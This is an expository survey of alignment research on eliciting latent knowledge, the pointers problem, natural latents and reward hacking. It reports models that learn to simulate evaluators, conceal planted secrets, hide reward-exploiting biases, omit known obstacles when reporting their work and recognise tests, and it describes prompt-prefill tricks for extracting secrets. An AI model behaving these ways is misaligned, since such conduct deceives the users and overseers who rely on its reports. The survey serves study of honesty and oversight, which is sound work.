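In this setting, a question is the name of a variable, and an answer is one of its possible values. Every variable has its own name, and the AI's world model contains the same variables as the real environment. So it is always clear what "sunshine" refers to, even though the AI may be wrong about how likely sunshine is or what causes it.

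### Truth and honesty

An answer is truthful, in Friedl and colleagues' definition, if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most likely. Let Y be the variable, o everything the AI observes, and P the probabilities in the AI's own world model. Then the answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o)

A football referee who relies on a good linesman will occasionally repeat a wrong call, and is then honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

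Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't reliably read an AI's beliefs. But they can reward true answers to questions they can check, and an AI gets the most reward by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a capable enough AI with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers may seem sufficient.

Statisticians have long known how to pay forecasters so that they earn the most by being honest. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK also requires the AI to stay honest after training, when nobody is checking or rewarding its answers.

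### Mistakes an AI can learn

Suppose the developers judge sunshine from the weather report and accept "sunny" for every warm, dry day. The weather station is on a coast where warm, dry days without wind are usually foggy, so the AI's world model gives a warm, dry, windless day only a 30% chance of sun. The honest answer for such a day is "not sunny", but the developers will always mark that wrong and "sunny" right.

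Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. A robustly capable AI earns as much reward as possible on average, even when conditions change, such as when the wind gauge jams. The AI earns reward by matching the evaluator, so wherever the two guesses differ, the AI that earns the most reports its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. This AI is the human simulator from the ELK report. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator because the evaluator could be a program.

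Random mistakes do less harm. Suppose the developers could see the sky but ticked the wrong box on one day in ten, at random. On a warm, dry, windless day, "not sunny" would match their verdict 66% of the time and "sunny" only 34%, so the honest answer would earn more reward.

### Perfect marks in training

The developers could respond by installing a webcam and training only on days when it shows the sky clearly, so that their marks are always right. By Theorem 5.2, a risk remains if they would judge wrongly under some conditions outside training. For example, the webcam might one day freeze on an old picture of blue sky.

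The proof compares two goals that the AI might acquire in training. One is to state the truth about the sky, and the other is to state what the developers will conclude. On every training day, the same answers achieve both goals, as with ARC's two reporters. If a storm arrives while the webcam is frozen, an AI that aims to state the truth will report the storm, but a human simulator will report sunshine.

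The theorem applies only to training that is "indifferent between robustly capable agents". Training is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. A human simulator gets perfect marks, so training that could produce any AI with perfect marks could produce a human simulator. The assumption therefore already contains much of the conclusion, and the proof doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is.

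The condition also leaves room for solutions. Developers might show that their training method favours simple rules and that honest reporting is the simpler rule, although ARC's counterexamples make this hard to guarantee. They might also inspect the AI's internal workings and reject any AI that predicts its evaluator's opinion. Rejecting AIs that perform badly wouldn't help, because a human simulator performs well. The theorem rules out certainty based on behaviour alone, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

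Friedl and colleagues list their assumption that people and the AI share the same variables as a limitation. They acknowledge that ontology mismatch may make ELK hard even to define, since it is unclear how an AI could honestly answer a question about a variable that "does not map to anything" in its world model. For example, their definition of honesty doesn't cover an AI whose model contains viruses when someone asks it about miasma. But in the webcam example, people and the AI share the concept of sunshine, and the AI can still fail to report it.

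### Detecting a fake diamond

Researchers need experiments to find out how often a system learns to imitate its evaluator. These require a model that has some piece of knowledge, and the researchers must know the right answer themselves to grade the model's answers.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned ARC's diamond vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that starts with an object called Diamond. Lines of code for a "protector" and a "robber" then add, remove or replace objects. Three checks measure the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and other lines of code have already set the results of the other two checks. The right answer depends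 on whether a Diamond object is still in the list at the end, which a computer can determine exactly.

They trained a language model to predict the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector for the diamond without giving it any right answers. They used 5,000 simple programs in which the checks were always accurate, and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three checks passed although the diamond was gone. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random case with a real diamond above a random case in which the checks passed but the diamond was gone. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

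One method used failed attempts at tampering. If a thief fools only two of the three checks, the disagreement shows that something odd has happened. The method learns what such cases look like inside the model, then searches for the same signs in cases where all the checks pass. It beat simple methods on the vault programs and on a set of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may forge the bank records instead. But none of the new methods closed much of the gap on a more realistic task, telling correct programs from wrong ones that happen to pass their tests.

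The stories give the clearest evidence of a failure to report. A detector trained on the right answers was almost perfect, so the information was available to the model, but no method without those answers did nearly as well. Some detectors trained only on simple, trustworthy stories did worse than guessing because they rated forged profits above real ones. Theorem 5.2 allows this kind of error. However, the right answers for the stories are less reliable than those for the vault, because they came from asking GPT-4 whether the money was really in the account.

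### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In sums, for example, Bob's mistake is to accept a total whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. Other questions asked which hemisphere a city is in or whether a review is favourable. The right answers came from arithmetic, geography and existing collections of labelled text. The researchers trained 96 models, one for each pairing of 12 question sets with eight base models.

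Mallen and colleagues then used probes to look for the right answers inside the models. A probe is a simple formula that turns some of a model's internal numbers into a single score. They trained each probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. Since the models give the right answers for Alice, a probe could have learned to detect either the right answer or whatever the model was about to output.

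The probes mostly detected the truth. The best type of probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best type recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores, or 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training questions. The share recovered varied by subject, from 92% on hard questions about hemispheres to 40% on hard science questions.

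A language model calculates in layers, each of which works on the results of the one before, and what a probe followed also depended on the layer it was applied to. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. A developer who picked a late layer could have ended up with something like a human simulator, and the probe's scores on Alice's questions wouldn't have revealed it.

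Mallen and colleagues also tested a version of ARC's idea of flagging unusual explanations. They built a detector from Alice's easy questions alone, then measured how well it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The best versions scored 0.95. The detector did worse on the sets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it was mainly responding to the mistakes rather than to the name Bob.

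### Models with planted secrets

Nobody asked the models to hide the mistakes in Bob's answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while claiming not to know the user's gender. A third obeys an instruction written in a simple code but refuses to reveal the instruction. In each case, the right answer was the secret the researchers chose.

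A smaller AI model, which knew only what kind of secret to look for, then had to guess it. In the most useful technique, the researchers wrote the first words of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model complete the sentence. This required no access to the model's internal numbers. This and a similar trick exposed the user's gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. The success rate rose when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

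Methods that read the model's internal numbers helped less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a question without working out the answer, so the answer may not be inside the model at that moment. The SmartVault's reporter wouldn't face this problem, since the predictor has to take any theft into account.

In an earlier draft of the study, the internal methods looked far better at finding the secret word because the models had trained on little besides their secrets, which left traces that were unusually easy to detect. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training. Knowledge that a model acquires in ordinary training may be even more spread out and harder to find.

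The activation oracle is probably the closest thing so far to ARC's reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested it on the same models in *Activation Oracles* (2025). It is a language model that receives another model's internal numbers along with a question in plain English, and answers the question. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers, where it had to say, for instance, whether a review was positive, what instructions a model had received or which words came just before a passage.

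The oracle was not trained on any model with a planted secret, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read a model's internal numbers. For the coded instruction, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. It did at least as well as the best prompting methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food. They then gave the oracle the internal numbers a model produced when reading only a person's name. Oracles for three open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, up from 5% without the special training, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The open models themselves could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, but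 they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so they may not have stored the facts very firmly.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and wasn't trained to express doubt. Someone asking it about something they couldn't check would have no easy way to tell a good answer from a guess. People could supply the answers to all its training examples, so the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 also affects the oracle.

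### Newer attempts

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to give a model a second, "honest" persona, which a short piece of text switches on. The main test used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward and to conceal this, so the persona's reports could be checked against Anthropic's list of biases. The persona detected the resulting hacks with 96% accuracy. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the biases and listed specific hacks, which they had never trained it to do. An outsider couldn't have recognised invented biases from the model's behaviour alone, so the persona was probably drawing on what the model had learned. According to the paper, the persona also relied to some extent on shortcuts, because a different model had written its training examples.

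A method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make use of the evaluator's limits. The model learns to answer for evaluators of varying quality, and after training the developers ask it to answer for an ideal one. A human simulator would then have to imitate someone who can't be fooled, whose answers would be true. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from better and worse ones. It might imitate an evaluator who is only a little more careful than the best one in training, much like the thorough observer that ARC's breaker used against the idea of a secret operator.

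Most of these experiments depend on knowledge or mistakes that researchers deliberately put into a model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using models that are already censored, so nobody has to invent a secret. Researchers would still need to know the censored facts to mark the answers.

That requirement limits what any experiment of this kind can measure. Researchers can test whether a model correctly reports a diamond, a sum or a secret word because they know what would make the report correct. They couldn't run the same test on whether the clinic's patients are less depressed if nobody could say what "depressed" refers to. Even a perfect score on all these tests would be evidence only about how well the model reports, not about what such words refer to.

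### How honestly do current models report their work?

AI companies mostly test whether a model accurately reports what it has just done. The right answer is usually in the record of the model's actions.

OpenAI has tried training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write "confessions". After each answer, the model writes a separate report on which instructions it followed and which it broke, and a grader rewards the report only for being honest and complete. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI δοκιμάζει «ομολογίες» στο ChatGPT για να αποκαλύπτει τις παραβιάσεις κανόνων*, a Greek news report, the model failed to confess in only 4.4% of the cases where it had broken a rule. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for the main answers. The model learned to exploit that grader, but its confessions became clearer, because admitting a fault was the easiest way to earn reward for a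 confession. This should work as long as honesty remains the easiest way to earn that reward. But the confession grader is also an evaluator, and if it made learnable mistakes, Theorem 5.1 implies that a capable enough model would learn to repeat them.

Newer models haven't always been more honest. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it more often obscured or misrepresented its actions to users in tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

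Good results on such tests are also becoming harder to interpret. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra already did this often enough that the testing company Apollo Research didn't regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. In a test, someone usually knows the right answer and will check the model's answer against it. A model that recognises this could be honest in the test and still behave differently when nobody can check.

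The system card describes the omitted obstacles as known, so the GPT-6.2 models apparently had the information they left out. Such an omission doesn't require an ontology mismatch. Suppose a model can't find a file it needs and doesn't report this. The user and the model both have the concept of a file, but the model may have treated the missing file as too minor to mention, or training may have taught it that people prefer reports without bad news.

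## Where do the pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge overlap?

The pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) overlap in ontology identification, the task of matching an AI's concepts to people's. The 2026 theorems on ELK assume that people and the AI share the same variables, so they don't cover this task.

An appendix to Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) calls the pointers problem "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification, which the report treats as a special case of ELK. In ontology identification, the AI predicts by calculating probabilities in a model of the world that corresponds in some way to the one people use, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. A footnote early in the report lists the pointers problem first among the most relevant earlier problems. ARC considered the title "narrow ontology identification"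 for the report, but chose a new name partly because it would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

Christiano and colleagues were very uncertain whether ontology identification, where the two problems overlap, made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty. They tentatively attributed the rest to learned optimisation, in which training produces a predictor that learns, plans or pursues goals. A predictor with its own goals might mislead people even if its concepts matched theirs exactly.

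Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's way of representing things is neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and nobody has good words for it. They don't expect real mismatches to look like their example of an AI that thinks in molecules or atoms. An AI might instead use ideas more abstract than ours, such as principles that describe how opinions spread through a society without referring to what any one person believes.

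### Where the two problems part

Suppose a court hires an interpreter for a witness. The interpreter may understand every word and still tell the judge whatever the judge seems ready to believe. This difficulty is part of ELK but not of the pointers problem. Even an honest interpreter has to decide what to say if the witness uses a word for a kind of relative that the judge's language can't express. The pointers problem includes this second difficulty, but narrow elicitation leaves it out.

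ARC calls the part it leaves out the "other half" of ontology identification. Research on this half, known as model splintering, starts from a translation that already works in ordinary cases and studies how to carry a goal over to cases where the translation breaks down.

A method that looks promising for the pointers problem can fail badly at ELK. De Blanc's search, for example, favours maps under which both ontologies predict the same observations. Christiano and colleagues describe how this fails if someone has tampered with the sensors. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and faked the camera's picture. In the human model, that picture is most likely if the diamond is safe, so the search matches the AI's state "stolen, with a fake picture" to the human state "safe", which is the same answer a human simulator would give.

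### Where would the values come from?

A 2022 response to ARC's report raised a puzzle about automatic methods of ontology identification. Suppose such a method is given correct answers to a factual question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, for a limited set of easy cases that people can judge. It must then produce a reporter that never wrongly answers yes and answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

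Researchers could use the method repeatedly. If the reporter is never wrong when it answers yes, each new yes is as reliable as a human answer, so they can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. As long as they can find a suitable predictor for each larger set, the process can't end until the reporter answers every case correctly. A limited set of answers about diamonds would then be enough to apply the word "diamond" correctly in every situation, including those nobody has imagined.

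That would be strange, because people often extend a concept to unfamiliar cases by asking what they need it for. The response gives the example of a paragliding event that separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence, the organisers had several sensible ways to classify the pilot and chose one according to their goals.

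A more striking example from the comments is a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but will starve because its body can't use ordinary food. A diamond changed in the same way would be as good as before. To extend both "healthy dog" and "diamond" correctly, the method would have to treat mirror-imaging as important for dogs but not for diamonds. That seems to require knowing what people value in each, yet the training data contained only factual answers. Designing the method to stop before such cases doesn't obviously help, because recognising them seems to require the same knowledge.

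One commenter objected that the argument changes what counts as a case. At first it covers only cases where the question has a clear answer, which excludes a diamond that someone has ground to dust, but later it includes cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. The method never needs to determine how to extend a concept if the unclear cases are excluded, but including them leaves little reason to expect a suitable predictor for every larger set. Another commenter suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", so that the AI could choose only plans with a clear yes. A third expected the process to stop at some smaller set, such as the cases that follow logically from the training data.

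The objection about changing cases seems right, and the response doesn't claim a formal proof of impossibility. It also doesn't show that the process would ever finish. If there are infinitely many cases, the method could add one every round and never reach most of them.

The dog example still shows how the two problems fit together. "Can the dog digest its food?" has a clear answer, and an honest reporter would give it. But the owner has to think to ask, and one who has never heard of mirror-image molecules probably won't. Factual answers may therefore be enough to train the reporter that ELK requires, as long as people ask the right questions, which they choose according to what they value.

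### Translating concepts or tracking the truth

Wentworth and Demski disagree about how an AI should handle a mismatch between its ontology and people's. Wentworth treats the ontologies as languages and looks for the most faithful translation between them, so that the AI can pursue a translated version of what people want. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI shouldn't simply use the best one it can find. He would have people judge whether the AI's estimates track the truth as people understand it, as they might with the prizewinning psychiatrist.

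Demski also argues that an AI should use a person's prior as well as their utility function. The prior is what the person believes before seeing the evidence and how they would respond to it. He means the prior they would endorse on reflection, not one that includes all their mistakes. Suppose an AI has a perfect copy of the person's utility function but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. Its plans may be excellent if the moon is made of cheese, but the person has no reason to trust them. Demski thinks the AI loses nothing by using the person's prior, because if the person would trust the AI's model after seeing the evidence for it, an AI that reasons from their prior will come to trust it too.

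A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggested that an AI could do better than its user, even if both start from the same prior, because it would have different ways to observe and act, including access to a computer it could program. By running programs, it could consider more hypotheses than a person can.

Wentworth replied to Demski that a general way to find correspondences probably does exist, as long as it can report an error when nothing matches, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero. Wentworth expected such errors to be fairly rare, and agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle them. Both writers therefore allow for cases with no good translation, and disagree mainly about how common those cases are.

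Demski's proposal also depends on solving ELK, or a very similar problem, because people who couldn't tell a direct translator from a human simulator might trust the wrong one.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth has since looked for conditions that guarantee a translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

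Wentworth and Lorell require both latent variables to satisfy a condition called mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

They then prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that she can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In practice this is usually only approximate, so they allow a small amount of uncertainty, ε:

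H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Suppose Alice has a bent coin and doesn't know its bias, the chance that it lands heads. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂, and the bias is her latent variable.

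The bias mediates between the batches. Suppose the first batch has 620 heads. Someone who doesn't know the bias should expect about 620 in the second batch too, but someone who knows the bias is 0.6 should expect 600 and attribute the extra 20 heads in the first batch to chance.

The bias is also nearly redundant. If it is p, the share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

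For 1,000 flips, this is at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. Either batch therefore lets Alice estimate the bias to within about 0.016, so she could lose the record of one batch and still know the bias well.

How the flips are grouped matters, because Alice can't work out the bias from a single flip. If the bias is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is about 0.29, and one flip reduces that only to 0.24. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide up what they observe, and recommend a few large groups over many small ones.

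Bob may never have thought about bias. His model might instead describe the coin's shape and weight and how Alice flips it. Alice can estimate the bias from either batch of flips, so the bias is part of what the two batches have in common. If Bob's description explains everything the batches have in common, it must also determine the bias, at least approximately.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob can choose any latent variable that mediates. He could use the full record of the first batch, which mediates because anyone who already has that record learns nothing by seeing it again. He could also use the record of the second. If Alice's latent variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either batch alone.

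Suppose Alice's latent variable consisted of the coin's bias and the day the mint made the coin. It would still mediate between the two batches, but neither batch reveals the day, so Bob's model could leave it out and Alice would lose her guarantee.

Small failures of the conditions cause only small errors. Wentworth and Lorell show this with a cruder variable, whether a batch contains more heads than tails. One batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the other, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Their theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

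### What this would settle

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem guarantees that any natural latent in the person's model is a function of the AI's latent variables. This answers part of the pointers problem, but it doesn't identify the function. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people and AI systems would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The conditions also make it easier to see why depression may not be a natural latent. Suppose the clinic's doctors take sleep and appetite as one observation, and worry and social life as the other. If depression were a natural latent, either pair would be enough to tell how depressed a patient was. But the clinic's patients sleep better and see fewer friends, so doctors would reach different answers from the two pairs. Mediation also fails if bad sleep directly causes worry, because a doctor who knew how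 depressed a patient was could still learn about their worry from their sleep.

This wouldn't prove that the AI has no variable for depression. The theorem covers every latent variable that Bob might use, so a concept that fails the test may still have a match in a particular model. An AI that has learned to predict what people write would probably need to represent depression somehow, because people often write about it.

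The guarantee also applies only where people and the AI make the same predictions, though they can disagree about other things. But ELK matters most where the AI predicts much better than people do. For example, a person who doesn't understand how a thief could fake the camera's picture won't share the AI's predictions about that picture.

Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a direct translator is possible for natural latents. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce that reporter rather than a human simulator that scores equally well. It also puts no limit on how complicated the translation can be, so it doesn't answer ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty.

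A concept can be natural even if it doesn't refer to what people think it refers to. Suppose the people of two neighbouring valleys blame their floods on an angry mountain god, when the actual cause is rain on the mountain, which feeds both rivers. The god's anger, as they use the phrase, can satisfy both conditions, because they can tell from either flood how angry the god is, and the anger explains why the valleys flood together. An AI that knows about rain can therefore translate "the god is furious" as "it is raining hard on the mountain", much as ARC would translate "miasma" as whatever usually causes outbreaks.

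This translation predicts floods well, but it doesn't determine whether the AI should divert the rain when people ask it to calm the god. Some of them only want dry houses and would be delighted. Others fear that they have done something wrong, and diverting the rain wouldn't help them. The theorem guarantees that the AI can recover the information in a concept, but people may care about something other than that information.

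### Are the examples too easy?

According to *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although arguments about human values often depend on concepts like these. The essay also criticises the loose connection between their mathematics and their examples, and lists concepts on which to test the theory, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

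Friendship might roughly pass the test. If two people help each other and joke together in March and again in September, either month shows that they are friends. But a quarrel in March can make good friends cooler toward each other in September, so their friendship doesn't explain everything the two months have in common. Nobody seems to have measured how large such errors are for the concepts people care about most.

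One reader of the essay doubted that an AI would necessarily have even the concept of a chair. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats vary a great deal, but each can seat one person. An AI that never sits down might have no reason to group them together unless it had to predict where people will sit.

Another reader proposed honesty. People who set ant traps get ants to carry poison home as food, but we wouldn't usually call those people dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that a far more capable AI might think of people the same way. Someone else replied that "honest" belongs with words like "pest" and "flourishing", which partly express approval or disapproval. If that is right, two reasoners could agree about everything they observe and still apply the word differently. Demski's approach may suit such concepts better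 than translation, because it leaves people to judge whether an AI is using the word well.

Some critics think the project tries to generalise too early. One compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many different things. Another complained that the theory groups particular objects, such as one tree, with categories, such as trees in general. The project is also small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, estimates that it has between one and ten full-time researchers. This may partly explain the lack of worked examples.

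### Do trained models share representations?

The theorem shows when a translation must exist, but only experiments can show how similar real models are. Wentworth and Lorell think there is already good evidence that different minds share many concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers have also found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks.

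In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A representation is the set of internal numbers that a network produces for a given input.

They tested this on pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption. They then counted how many picture–caption pairs were on both lists. The lists overlapped more for more capable models.

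In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can look more alike because of how similarity is measured. Some similarity scores rise with the number of values in each layer's representation, even if the two representations are unrelated. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. They measured these effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched.

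Shared neighbours are less likely to occur by chance. If two unrelated models each list 10 neighbours from a set of 1,000 items, on average only about 1% of the neighbours will match.

Other researchers have challenged both the original hypothesis and this correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between items from the distances between them, and notes that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in more than scale. It reports that relations converge even across a whole set of items, as measured by the shortest network of links that connects them all. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models they studied joined an item to its nearest neighbour. That measure therefore mostly repeats the evidence about neighbours.

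Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. They also question why the convergence in overall structure disappeared, since correcting the best score among many pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, this correction turned a strong positive trend (0.68) into a strong negative one (−0.85). When they compared layers at fixed positions instead, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that whether overall structure converges is still an open question.

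*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports less encouraging evidence from language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models scored 0.864 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, while trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their design must account for much of their similarity. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. However, the measure was centred kernel alignment, which Gröger and colleagues found could be high by chance, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to the trained models.

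*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that apparent agreement between models may partly reflect accidental correlations. It recommends looking at what models use their representations for. Two models might place the same pictures close together without using that similarity for the same purpose.

Even if models converge, someone still has to match their representations to human concepts. One reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested that the world's complexity makes this easier. Two unlabelled maps of an old city with crooked streets probably line up in only one way, while maps of a city with a perfectly regular grid line up in several. If human and AI concepts form similarly irregular patterns, researchers might be able to match them with few labels.

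This would help more with the pointers problem than with ELK. In ordinary pictures, a diamond is nearly always there when a person would think it is. "There is a diamond" and "a person would think there is a diamond" therefore have almost the same neighbours, and a method that matches concepts by their neighbours could easily confuse them. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues point out that researchers searching a network for a neuron that represents the diamond might find one that represents what a person would think. To tell the difference, they would have to check how the neuron relates to others.

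## Where does the pointers problem overlap with Goodhart effects and reward hacking?

The term "pointers problem" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is the question of what a person's latent variables correspond to. The broad sense also includes finding a reward that still tracks what people want when an AI optimises for it, so it covers avoiding Goodhart effects and most reward hacking. *The Pointers Problem* defines the narrow sense, but Wentworth used the broad one when defending the post in its comments.

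### Understanding a request without acting on it

Wentworth imagines training an AI to maximise how often a person pushes a button. The person offers to push it in return for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still hand over a design with bad side effects, as long as the person is unlikely to notice them before pushing the button. Language models have since similarly gamed the scoring in coding tests, even though they could state what the user wanted.

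Ngo suggested calling this difficulty the motivation problem. Once designers have found the part of an AI's world model that matches a human concept, they still have to make the AI care about it. Ngo imagined talking to an alien until both sides agreed on what "happiness" means, though the alien might still not care whether people are happy. This seems very different from the difficulty with a child who believes in ghosts, and Ngo thought that using one name for both would confuse people.

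Wentworth replied that the two are closely related. If the alien learns only from rewards, those rewards must track what people want in every way that matters, with no room for Goodhart effects. Wentworth counts this requirement as part of the pointers problem. If you reward the alien whenever someone smiles, it may learn to tell jokes or to hold people's mouths in a smile. By Wentworth's standard, a reward that would reinforce both behaviors doesn't yet point to happiness.

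Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a training objective that captures what people want, from inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Wentworth told Ngo that outer alignment is mostly the pointers problem. Ngo asked whether solving outer alignment and reward tampering together would solve the pointers problem in machine learning, and Wentworth answered that reward tampering didn't need to be included. Wentworth gave no reason, but a plausible one is that better measurement wouldn't prevent tampering. The clinic's system could edit the patients' records even if the questionnaire measured depression perfectly.

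Demski draws the boundaries differently, treating Goodhart's law as background but including wireheading, which covers the edited records, in the pointers problem. He says the pointers problem is arguably all of outer alignment, but prefers to call it a particular view of outer alignment, in which the main question is how to aim an AI at things that may not exist in the way people suppose.

The table shows which of the clinic's troubles belong to the pointers problem in each usage.

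| What goes wrong | Narrow sense | Wentworth's broad sense | Demski's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite corresponds to "depression" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients learn to describe bad weeks cheerfully | No | Yes | As background |
| The system edits the records | No | No | Yes |

Choosing between these usages is partly a matter of taste, since everyone in the exchange agrees that designers need a good reward. But the broad sense can make the narrow problem look more common than it is. The self-driving cars that blocked the motorway ramps are an example of the pointers problem in the broad sense, because their reward was badly chosen, but they aren't evidence that "commuting time" fails to refer to anything.

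### Keeping atrocities out of the news

Wentworth's example of the hidden genocide shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses. An AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and learns from the person's rankings. Suppose there are 100 worlds, 20 of which have a genocide under way. In 4 of those 20, the pictures include news reports about mass graves, and the person ranks these worlds last. The person ranks the other 96 equally, because nothing in their pictures looks wrong.

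The rule "genocide is bad" correctly predicts the person's view of only 84 of the 100 worlds, because it gives a low rank to the 16 where the killing is hidden. The rule "mass graves in the news are bad" predicts all 100 correctly. An AI that learns only from the rankings will probably adopt the second rule. It could then satisfy that rule either by preventing massacres or by preventing anyone from reporting them.

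This is a Goodhart effect, with the rankings as the proxy. If the AI earned reward for high rankings, it would also be reward hacking. Wentworth presents it as a symptom of the pointers problem, in which the AI confuses the person's utility with their estimate of it. The person cares about u(X), but the AI maximises

E[u(X) | pictures]

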